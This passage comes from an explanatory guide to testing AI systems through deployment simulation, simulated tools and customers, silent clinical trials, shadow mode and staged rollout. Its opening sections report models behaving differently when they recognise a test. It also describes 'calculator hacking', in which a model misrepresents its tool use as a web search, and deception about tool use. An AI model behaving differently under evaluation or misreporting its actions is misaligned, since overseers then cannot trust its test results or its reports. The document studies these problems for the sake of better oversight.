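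Both experiments suggest that tests make models look safer than they are, but Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose worsened them substantially.

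These findings may conflict less than they seem to. peralice's added line mentions a benchmark and also hints at what it measures, and that kind of hint mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. A model that infers it is being tested for cheating may become more honest, while one that infers it is being tested on finishing the job may continue despite a warning that would stop it in real use. If so, testers need to know whether a model recognises a test and what it infers the test is for.

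A team can run a similar experiment on its own tests by telling the model in half the runs that it is being tested. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misbehaviour from 10% to 5%, the team needs about 430 runs with this message and 430 without. A difference would show that the model is sensitive to being tested. Finding no difference would be much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the message adds almost no information if the model already suspects a test in 96% of runs. To find out how such a model behaves when it isn't suspicious, the team needs a test that the model doesn't recognise as one.

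### Continuing real conversations with a new model

The most direct way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real use. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. OpenAI already had records of how people talked to earlier models in ChatGPT, and the method uses them to forecast how a new model will behave:

1. The team draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, and deletes everything after it.
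2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment as close to production as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The team adds any important new kinds to its list, then freezes the way it measures each one. In OpenAI's case, each measure is a set of instructions to another language model that grades the replies. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
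5. If the company releases the model, the team runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

The team freezes its measures for the same reason that it fixes release conditions before testing.

Like a replayed drive, the simulation can't show how anyone would have reacted to a different decision. A user who gets a worse answer may complain or press harder, but the test ends after one reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found that it didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. That finding may not hold for harms that build up over a long conversation.

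The method made the tests harder to recognise. On all three measures of evaluation awareness, GPT-5.2's rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real ones. Conventional tests produced rates at least seven times as high as real conversations did, and sometimes more than a thousand times as high.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment and sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use.

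They first tested whether the simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. In categories that both methods covered and where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, and Challenging Prompts did so 54% of the time.

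Those percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation predicted 12 correctly and Challenging Prompts 7. The two methods disagreed in five cases, and the simulation was right each time. If they were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same method about 6% of the time. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where Challenging Prompts couldn't predict a change because it had found no failures in any model. The simulation's advantage is therefore plausible but rests on little data.

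Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. However, a team can forecast without any simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance.

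The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and less accurate in 6 of the 9 where they changed less. This is useful in a warning system, since a forecast of "no change" can never give a warning. But a team deciding on release doesn't yet know which rates will change that much, so it can't rely on the simulation only in those categories.

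The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release of GPT-5.4, and these beat neither the old rates nor Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The published results use these later forecasts, and the researchers corrected some errors in the comparison data after the outcomes were known. The results are good evidence about the method, but weaker evidence about what OpenAI could have known on the day of release.

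The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues later found that the same method would have discovered the behaviour before the release of a different model, GPT-5.1, in which it first appeared.

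### Where the error came from

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed since the team collected its sample, or because the test environment differs from production. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations. Let A be its rate of misbehaviour when it continues conversations that users had with GPT-5.2, which is the forecast. Let B be its rate when it continues conversations that users later had with GPT-5.4 itself, and C its real rate in production. Then:

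A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

A and B come from the same model in the same test environment, so A / B measures the effect of the conversation sample. B and C come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so B / C measures how closely the test environment matches real use.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8. The researchers suspect that they generated replies with different software than ChatGPT uses, and say they have since fixed this.

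The two errors can also cancel out. If the environment halves the rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be right, and the team may trust the next forecast even when only one of the errors is present.

C doesn't exist until the company has released the new model, so a team can't make this full calculation in time for the decision. But the team can do a similar check on the old model by having that model continue a sample of its own conversations, then comparing the result with its known rate in production. A large difference would point to a fault in the environment before anyone relied on a forecast for the new model.

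Testing with recent conversations probably helps too. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those weeks, so some of that variation may not have come from users.

### Simulated tools

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it can make hundreds of tool calls, each of which may read or change something outside the conversation. A team would have to recreate every file, database and web service as it was at the time of the call. If the team connected the unreleased model to the live systems instead, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict.

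Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI's employees using Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original record, so that an identical call could receive an identical response, including a failed connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
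- a searchable collection of past calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

To judge the realism, they showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. When the simulation was produced without the four kinds of help, the model mistook it for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

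That is an impressive result, but the judge was based on GPT-5.4, the same model that ran the simulator, and might have missed differences that another model would detect. A simulated response can also be realistic but wrong. If the simulator reports that a deletion succeeded when the real service would have refused it, the candidate model may then take an action it would never have taken in production.

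### Simulated customers at Nubank

Many companies have no records of real conversations for a new product, or want to test replies over several turns. They can simulate customers instead, as Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, does. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank tests new versions of an agent that helps customers with their bank cards. One language model plays a customer with a particular problem and manner, and replies to the agent. When the agent calls a tool, for example to change a delivery address, a simulator intercepts the call and returns an invented result. These results have to stay consistent, so a record can't change between two lookups unless the agent has done something to change it.

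Nubank first states what a change to the agent should improve and how large an improvement would count. It then runs the current and changed agents through the same simulation, and gives the changed version a live trial with real customers only if it meets that criterion. Because the simulation is only a filter, it has to show which version is better but doesn't need to reproduce the exact success rate in production.

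To check this, Alcobaça and colleagues compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions that Nubank had already released. The versions' average scores in simulation correlated highly with their scores in real use. With only four versions, though, a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in 24.

The live trials are better evidence that the filter is useful. The team ran 29 configurations of models and settings through more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked one to replace the model in use. With real customers, the share of sessions that ended without a request for human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. An earlier trial found a large gain in satisfaction, but it compared a new agent with an older one that handled fewer kinds of request, so the gain can't be attributed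 to simulation alone. None of these trials shows how many good versions the filter rejected, because rejected versions never reached customers. Two of the paper's authors also work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

Alcobaça and colleagues say that the method doesn't test the bank's own systems. Suppose the real card service takes 20 seconds to confirm a replacement, and the agent orders a second card because it hasn't received a reply. A simulator that always responds immediately wouldn't reveal this. It also wouldn't reveal that the service had saved an address incorrectly or let the agent open another customer's account. The bank can look for such faults in a staging environment by connecting the agent to a copy of the card service that contains only fictitious customers.

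### Rare and severe harms

Random samples of ordinary conversations contain very few dangerous ones. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, and the service handles 10 million a day. This would happen about once a day, but a simulation of a million conversations would have a 90% chance of containing no such failure. By the zero-failure bound, finding none would be compatible with up to 30 failures a day.

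If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it will also produce 100 false alarms in a million conversations, and someone would have to pick out the one real failure among them, if there was one. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. This result rules out only kinds that occur in at least one in about 35,000 replies, assuming that the audit catches any kind that appears ten times.

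Importance sampling can help with known dangers, but a new model may be able to do things that no user asked of the old one. If the old model couldn't attack a computer network, few people will have asked it to, so its conversations provide little evidence about how a model with that ability will respond to such requests.

Testers therefore still have to write hostile and unusual scenarios themselves. OpenAI recommends conventional tests for rare but severe risks, and simulation for the range of problems likely to appear in ordinary use. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built adversarial tests from the observed failures. It reports that improving results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production, though it was also adding other safeguards at the time.

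A model is likely to recognise many adversarial tests, which weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. A model that never helps to build a weapon in an obvious test may still help a plausible customer. One that does help has shown that it can and sometimes will, whether or not it recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. But Hsu and Arnesen's results show that the failure rate in such a test can be higher than in real use, so a team shouldn't use it to predict the real rate.

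### Privacy and access for outside evaluators

Deployment simulation uses people's private conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, removed identifying information automatically, and published only totals and comparisons. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' programs that use OpenAI's models.

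These exclusions also limit what the forecasts cover. The sample leaves out business accounts and conversations with attachments, so a low forecast rate for ChatGPT is weak evidence of how the model would behave in a hospital whose staff use a business account and attach patients' letters. The hospital could run its own simulation on its own records. But if the model runs on the supplier's computers, the hospital would have to send patients' messages there, and it would need the same permissions and protection as for any other use of live data in testing.

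An outside evaluator usually has no such records. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had three models each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

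WildChat is useful for a rough comparison, but not for deciding whether a model meets a strict release condition. OpenAI notes that people now use AI quite differently, so WildChat's old conversations may not bring out the same failures as current use would. They also contain little of the tool use that makes agents risky. Because they come from ChatGPT, they may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models.

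Evaluators outside the company that developed a model generally can't see its full reasoning, which graders use to detect deception. When Williams and colleagues withheld the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although a difference that size could be due to chance.

A developer could give outsiders stronger evidence without handing over any conversations. An outside evaluator could write the graders and specify how to draw the sample, and the developer could run the graders on its own computers and return only the counts. The evaluator would still need to verify that the developer had followed the instructions, for example by having an auditor inspect the process on site. Publishing the forecasts before release would also help, because the developer couldn't quietly revise them after seeing how the model behaves with real users.

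## Silent trials on live data

In a silent trial, the hospital's alarm scores current patients, but the scores go to a file that ward staff can't open. Later, the team compares the scores with what happened to each patient. Engineers who build cars or online services call this shadow mode.

A silent trial can expose mistakes in how a team chose its earlier test cases. In *DEPLOYR*, a paper on software for running models inside Stanford's hospital records, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) warn about tests that exclude patients for reasons nobody could know when the prediction was made. For example, if developers excluded everyone who went home within eight hours, their test contained fewer stable patients than a real ward. The live alarm has to score those patients too, because nobody knows in advance when they will leave.

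Staff are unlikely to notice such problems once a system is in use, because each doctor sees alerts one patient at a time and gets little idea of the overall error rate. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm for life-threatening reactions to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

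### The procedure

1. The team connects the system to the inputs it will use after release, through a link that lets it read but not write.
2. It hides the outputs from the staff who treat the patients, and from anyone who will later judge what happened to them.
3. It freezes the model, the alert threshold and the rules for sending alerts.
4. It writes down what will count as a true case, who will decide, and how long after the prediction they will look.
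5. It logs every input that is missing, late or outside the operating domain, and every prediction that fails or arrives too late.
6. At the planned end, it compares the results with the release conditions.
7. It proceeds, repairs the system or stops, under rules it wrote before the trial.

The rules for sending alerts belong in step 3 because many hospitals mute an alarm for some time after it goes off. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined a later version of the Epic model at one regional health system. When the calculation included muting, the model performed barely better than chance, probably because early false alerts had muted later ones that would have come closer to when patients fell ill. A silent trial that counts every high score as an alert would miss this effect.

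Some researchers would leave risk thresholds adjustable during a silent trial. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists choosing thresholds among the uses of such a trial, and *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes refining them during one. Live data suit this well, but the cases used to set a threshold can't also provide an independent test of it. A team that wants to do both needs one period for adjusting the threshold and a separate one for testing it.

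The log in step 5 helps with repairs and also changes the trial's result. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running silent trials of models that read tissue slides. According to the paper, such a system can fail to find an eligible case, find that the slide is unavailable, crash during the computation, or return a result too late to be useful. If the patient was deteriorating, the hospital should count any such failure as a missed case. Suppose the alarm catches 90% of deteriorating patients when everything works, but the data feed omits 5% of patients and 4% of correct alerts arrive too late. A team that counted only timely scores would report 90%, but the hospital's real sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 82%, which is below the 84% it needs.

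In step 7, the alarm moves to supervised use only if it meets every release condition. If the log points to a particular fault, the team can repair it, but the alarm needs a new trial if the repair changes the model or its inputs. If the alarm fails and nobody can find out why, the team should stop.

### A kidney model that flagged every scan

Some babies have a kidney that swells because urine doesn't drain properly. The swelling often goes away, but some babies need surgery to clear a blockage. Doctors follow these children with ultrasound scans for years, and sometimes order tests that involve needles, catheters and radiation. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tested a model that predicts from an ultrasound scan which kidneys will need surgery.

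On a random fifth of the original data, the model gave a blocked kidney a higher score than an unblocked one 90% of the time. This is an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, the model detected 92% of blocked kidneys and correctly cleared 69% of the others.

From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on scans from clinic visits while doctors treated the children as usual. On 523 kidney scans from 150 children, AUROC fell to 0.50. The model flagged every kidney as blocked, so its sensitivity was 100% and it would have passed a release condition that covered only sensitivity.

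The researchers considered three explanations. The new patients were younger, 35 weeks old on average compared with 61. A larger share of the blocked kidneys were on the right. The new images were also PNG files, whereas the model had learned from JPEGs, a format that discards some fine detail to save space. The researchers tried corrections for each:

| Version of the model | Scans | AUROC | Blocked kidneys detected | Other kidneys cleared |
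|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With the child's age and the kidney's side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| With images saved as JPEGs | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| With both changes | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| With both changes, retrained on more data | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

Kwong and colleagues attribute the recovery to correcting all three differences, but their figures show that the file format accounted for nearly all of it. The original test could not have revealed the fault, because its images were JPEGs too.

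The second silent trial, with 711 new scans, is the better evidence that the repaired model works. The researchers had used the first trial's scans to find the repair and retrain the model, so those scans were no longer an independent test. The final version still wrongly flagged 46% of the unblocked kidneys. Surgery is also an imperfect measure of whether a kidney is blocked, since the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgment and the family's wishes.

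### Smaller drops in other trials

Other silent trials have found smaller changes. *From prediction to practice* describes a 13-month trial of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 over 5,882 appointments, partly because the mix of appointments had changed. Prostate scans, for example, had risen from 2% or 3% of the total to 5%. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, a model that predicts the results of genetic tests for blood disorders did as well on live cases (0.77) as on old ones (0.76). However, the live sample was small, and its results are compatible with any value from 0.66 to 0.87.

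Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, ran a silent trial of language-model agents that search doctors' notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the heart or lungs. From May to July 2025, the agents processed 884 notes. The researchers measured their performance with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls if the system misses real events or reports false ones. The agents scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects in old notes and 0.72 in the live trial. The researchers expected some decline because the patients and the style of the notes had changed. But the live score also covers the cause of each side effect and how certain the doctor was, so the change of measure may explain some of the drop.

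The closest real counterpart to the hospital alarm is CHARTwatch, which predicts deterioration on a general medical ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports that its silent trial began in November 2019. The team had planned a four-month trial but extended it by six months when the ward was reorganised because of the pandemic. During the trial, the hospital switched to a more sensitive version of a blood test for heart damage, and the team had to rescale the values. The data feeds for medications and nurses' notes were also unreliable, so the team removed both inputs and found that the model did just as well without them.

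The trial also predicted the rate of false alerts fairly well. The developers had chosen a threshold at which they expected 40% of the patients who triggered an alert to deteriorate. In the silent period 31% did, or 2.3 false alerts for each correct one, and in the first 19 months of live use 27% did, or 2.7 false alerts for each correct one. Clinicians had recommended two false alerts for each correct one. The hospital released the alarm even though the silent trial had missed that ratio, so the ratio was a design target, not a release condition.

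### How long the alarm has to run

Suppose the hospital expects its alarm to have a sensitivity of about 85% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If s is the expected sensitivity and d the margin, the number of deteriorating patients it needs is:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d² = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

The hospital treats 10,000 adults a year, or about 27 new patients a day, and 5% of them deteriorate. At that rate, the silent trial needs 3,920 patients, about 196 of whom would deteriorate, and takes 143 days. If only 2% deteriorated, the trial would need 9,800 patients for the same number of deteriorations. A larger hospital that admits 70 patients a day would take 140 days to admit 9,800.

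The daily figure has to count new patients, not occupied beds. The CHARTwatch ward had about 84 patients on an average day but 4,000 admissions a year, or 11 a day. A team that confused the two would expect to see 9,800 patients there in under four months, but it would take almost two and a half years.

Showing that the alarm is good enough can take more patients than measuring its sensitivity to within 5 points. The hospital required 87% sensitivity on stored records to allow for a drop of up to three points on new data. The silent trial already uses new data, so the hospital can apply the 84% minimum from its safety calculation. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 84%, the alarm has to catch at least 174 of the 196 patients, or 89%. It has about a 76% chance of doing so if its true sensitivity is 90%, but only about a 27% chance if its true sensitivity is 87%. In the second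 case, the hospital would need about 870 deteriorating patients, or 21 months of data, to raise the chance to 80%.

Sensitivity estimates are less precise for small groups of patients. A group that makes up a tenth of the 196 cases has about 20, so its sensitivity can be estimated only to within 16 percentage points. Because the hospital set a minimum of just 56% for each group, catching 16 of the 20 cases would still be enough to show that sensitivity in that group exceeds the minimum.

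False alerts take much less time to measure. The hospital allows five per 100 patient-days, or about 48 a week. The team would notice an alarm that produced twice as many within a week or two, and one that flagged everyone, like the kidney model, on the first day. The team can therefore apply a stopping rule for false alerts from the first week, instead of waiting five months to reject an alarm that nurses can't use.

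### Shadow mode in cars

In April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told investors how the company had used shadow mode for a network that predicts when a car in the next lane will cut in. Tesla installed the network in customers' cars, where it made predictions but controlled nothing. Moments later, the car's sensors recorded whether the other driver had cut in. Tesla collected the wrong predictions, retrained the network on them and repeated the process before letting it influence the driving. The talk described a method and didn't report a trial, so it is weak evidence of how well the network worked. Because the repeated retraining was part of development, a release test would need a further silent period with the network frozen.

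A carmaker has far more data than a hospital. If 10,000 customers each drive 30 miles a day, and the software would brake for no reason once every 10,000 miles, engineers get about 30 such cases to examine every day.

A predicted cut-in is easy to check because it either happens or doesn't, but a driving decision is harder to judge. If the software would have braked and the driver didn't, the software may have been wrong or the driver may have been lucky, so someone has to examine these disagreements. Shadow mode won't reveal cases where the driver and the software made the same mistake unless something else, such as a collision, draws attention to them.

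When the software disagrees with the human driver, the car continues along the path the human chose, as in a replayed drive. Each disagreement therefore tests a single decision and not what would have followed from it. The team can run a short simulation of the software's choice from that moment, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. This problem is much smaller for a hospital alarm that never acts on its own.

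### Few rules for running a trial

Hospitals have no formal guidelines for running silent trials. For *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) searched for trials published between 2015 and 2025, screened 891 articles and kept 75. Campanella and colleagues report that these 75 came from 16 countries.

The 75 articles differed widely in what they called a silent trial and in the trial's purpose. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC or the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer described checking the outputs against what clinicians found on site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied. The articles also contained relatively little on how people would use the system or on consulting the patients and staff it would affect.

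A silent trial can cover some of those neglected topics, even though nobody acts on the outputs. During the kidney trial, the researchers surveyed 44 patients and families. About two-thirds supported using AI in their care, and some of the others worried that it would replace contact with their doctor. The researchers also found that a new user could get a prediction from the software in under a minute.

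The review is part of CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational AI Trials, an international project to write the missing guidance. The project grew out of Melissa McCradden's work with the AI team at the Hospital for Sick Children. The Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025) lists three goals: to find out how hospitals run silent trials now, to gather expert opinion for practical guidance, and to produce materials for patients, clinicians, developers and decision-makers. The project uses the term "translational trial" rather than "silent trial" because these trials are meant to cover law, ethics, cost and human factors as well as accuracy. Health AI Partnership's undated event notice, *The CANAIRI in the coal mine*, mentions early findings from a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions to work towards agreement.

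McCradden wants silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). In the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI*, she calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard", based on her experience in Toronto. Much of the case for silent trials comes from people who run them, and four of the kidney study's researchers also wrote CANAIRI's founding paper. They have strong evidence that a silent trial can catch a serious fault, but nobody has shown how often that happens. Published trials can't show how often, because teams may be less likely to write about models they abandoned.

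### What a silent trial can't measure

Nobody receives the alerts during a silent trial, so it provides no evidence about how staff would respond. The hospital assumed in its safety calculation that they would act on 90% of correct alerts. At St. Michael's, nurses were supposed to measure a patient's vital signs every four hours after an alert, but did so after about 65% of alerts in the first months of live use. In the example, an alarm with 84% sensitivity would reduce deaths from ten a year to five if staff acted on 90% of correct alerts, but only to nine if they acted on 65%.

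The trial also leaves out the alarm's effect on its own inputs. After a live alert, a nurse checks the patient, and the new readings change the next score. During a silent trial, staff take readings only for other reasons, so the alarm may have older data about some patients than it would in live use.

Existing care changes the outcomes too. Suppose the alarm flags 100 patients, and 60 of them would get worse without extra treatment. If nurses notice and treat 30 of those in time, the records will show 30 correct alerts and 70 false ones. Clinicians who haven't seen the scores can correct part of this error by reviewing a sample of records and judging which patients needed urgent attention. But an alert about a patient the nurses were already treating wouldn't have helped, so the corrected figure overstates the alarm's value to the ward.

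This distortion gets worse after release, when the alarm starts to prevent the outcomes it predicts. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, warn that a model retrained on data from this period may learn that dangerous signs are harmless, because patients who had them were treated early and survived. The silent trial is therefore the hospital's last chance to record outcomes that the alarm hasn't influenced, and the team should keep those data for comparison with later versions.

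### Alarms that nobody sees

During the 143 days, the alarm may correctly flag a patient who then dies because nobody noticed the decline. A relative could reasonably ask why the hospital did not show the warning to staff.

Staff shouldn't necessarily have trusted a warning just because it turned out to be right. The kidney model was right about all 136 scans of blocked kidneys in its first silent trial because it flagged every scan. Doctors who saw its predictions would have learned nothing from them, and might have put other children through painful tests. Patients in a silent trial also still receive the usual care.

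The hospital estimates that ten patients a year die because of late detection. An alarm that works as planned would save five of them, so delaying it for a 143-day trial would lead to about two deaths. But if nurses relax their checks and staff act on timely alerts for only a quarter of deteriorating patients, deaths would rise to 15 a year. Releasing that alarm immediately would cause about two extra deaths over the same 143 days, and more after that until someone noticed the problem. On these figures, skipping the trial makes sense only if the hospital is already well over 50% sure that the alarm works.

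The case for hiding scores from staff weakens as evidence accumulates. The team can plan one early look at the results, for example after 100 deteriorating patients, with a stricter pass mark because the extra look gives the model another chance to pass by luck. Showing staff only the most extreme scores is harder to justify because it assumes those scores are reliable, which the trial is meant to test.

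When a harm develops slowly, there is still time to act on a prediction made during a silent trial. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) describes a model that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, ran in shadow mode to predict which tenants would need homelessness services within a year. If the model correctly flagged tenants during the trial, the county could have offered them rent money before they lost their homes. But this money is limited, and giving it to people flagged by an untested model could have meant refusing others who had applied.

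That objection doesn't apply to a model that finds a possible tumour on a scan that a doctor has already read as clear. A second look takes little effort and may still save the patient. In a silent trial of such a model, the researchers should record the original reading, then have a named clinician outside their team promptly review the disagreement and contact the patient's doctor if the finding looks real.

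## First live use under supervision and in steps

After the silent trial, the hospital's alarm starts paging nurses, and its mistakes can affect patients. The team can limit the harm by starting on one ward, making sure someone can correct the alarm, and adding wards only when the results justify it. Test pilots have worked this way for decades, but the method is harder to apply to learned systems, which give less warning before they fail.

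### How flight testers widen the envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. On early flights, the crew stay well inside the predicted envelope. They then increase one of these three by a small step, and engineers on the ground compare the measurements with predictions before clearing the next step.

Flight testers increase speed in small steps because of flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing. At each new speed, the crew shake the aircraft and engineers measure damping, or how quickly the vibration dies away. Suppose damping is 4.0% at 300 knots, 3.5% at 320 and 3.0% at 340. If the trend continues, it will be 2.5% at 360 knots. The team has set a minimum of 2%, so it approves a flight at 360. If damping measured on that flight is only 1.8%, the team stops, even though the aircraft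 flew without trouble.

The testers therefore stop when a margin shrinks, before anything fails. They also rely on calculation for conditions they never fly in. American rules for large aeroplanes require a manufacturer to show by analysis that the aircraft won't flutter at speeds 15% above its design dive speed, but the crew don't have to fly that fast.

Other fields widen different things:

| Field | What the team widens | Who can step in |
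|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | Speed, altitude and load | The test pilot, with engineers watching live measurements |
| Medicine | Patients, wards and hours of the day | The clinician |
| Driverless cars | Roads, speeds, weather and passengers | A safety driver in the car |
| Online services | The share of users | An engineer who can restore the old version |

The method transfers only partly to a learned system. Damping usually changes smoothly with speed, so a good result at 340 knots is evidence about 345. But a car that handles 1,000 junctions in daylight may still fail at dusk, without any warning sign in its daytime record. The team can look for a substitute for damping, such as how close the car comes to pedestrians or how often its safety driver has to intervene. It should also treat each new kind of road or patient as a new test instead of a small extension of the last one.

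### Early studies with patients

DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) is a guideline for reporting small, early studies of AI that advises clinicians. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should report how often clinicians followed the advice, what errors occurred, whether users improved with practice, and how the system changed during the study. The guideline covers what to publish, so a hospital still has to decide how many patients to include and when to stop.

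In the United States, a company that wants to study an unapproved device on patients generally needs an investigational device exemption. If the device poses a significant risk, both the FDA and an ethics board must approve the study. The FDA generally expects the earliest studies of a new device to start with fewer than ten patients. If a company decides that an unexpected harm makes the risk unreasonable, it must end the affected part of the study within five working days of deciding this, and no later than 15 working days after first hearing about the harm.

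The hospital would admit about 570 adults to its wards in fifteen working days (three weeks), so it needs a faster rule of its own.

Supervision should also look for patients the alarm misses. A nurse who gets a false alert can examine the patient and dismiss the alert, but when the alarm misses a patient, nothing prompts the staff to check. During the first step, the hospital should keep its ordinary checks unchanged, and a research nurse should examine a random sample of patients whom the alarm hasn't flagged.

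This step is also the first chance to test the hospital's assumption that nurses check patients less closely when they have an alarm. On a ward that admits 11 patients a day, only about 17 would deteriorate in a month. Those cases would be enough to reveal if staff were ignoring most alerts, but far too few to measure how much they had relaxed their checks.

### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the main results of a much larger study of live use, a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Half had ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray. For the others, software gave each X-ray a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and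 the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. Some of these are cancers that the screening missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
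| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also made 44% fewer readings. A test on stored X-rays could have shown whether the software gave cancers high scores, but neither that test nor a silent trial could have shown how a radiologist working alone reads an image labelled low-risk.

The trial is strong evidence that this way of working doesn't miss many more cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI passed because even an 18% increase is below the 20% limit the researchers had set before the trial.

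The evidence that women benefit is weaker. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. The next screening might have caught some of the other 65 anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help separate the two, because earlier detection would leave fewer cancers to find.

The trial also had a safety check after 80,000 women had joined. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.1 in the other group. The minimum they had set for the AI group was 3 per 1,000, which was lax because screening that found 40% fewer cancers than the ordinary method would have passed.

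Enrolment began in April 2021, so the main results took almost five years. The supplier has since released newer versions of the software. Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional randomized trials are too slow and rigid for clinical AI, and recommend adaptive trials combined with continuous monitoring. The delay supports their argument. But monitoring only the AI group wouldn't have shown that ordinary screening found fewer cancers, so even an adaptive trial needs a comparison group.

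### The Uber test car in Tempe

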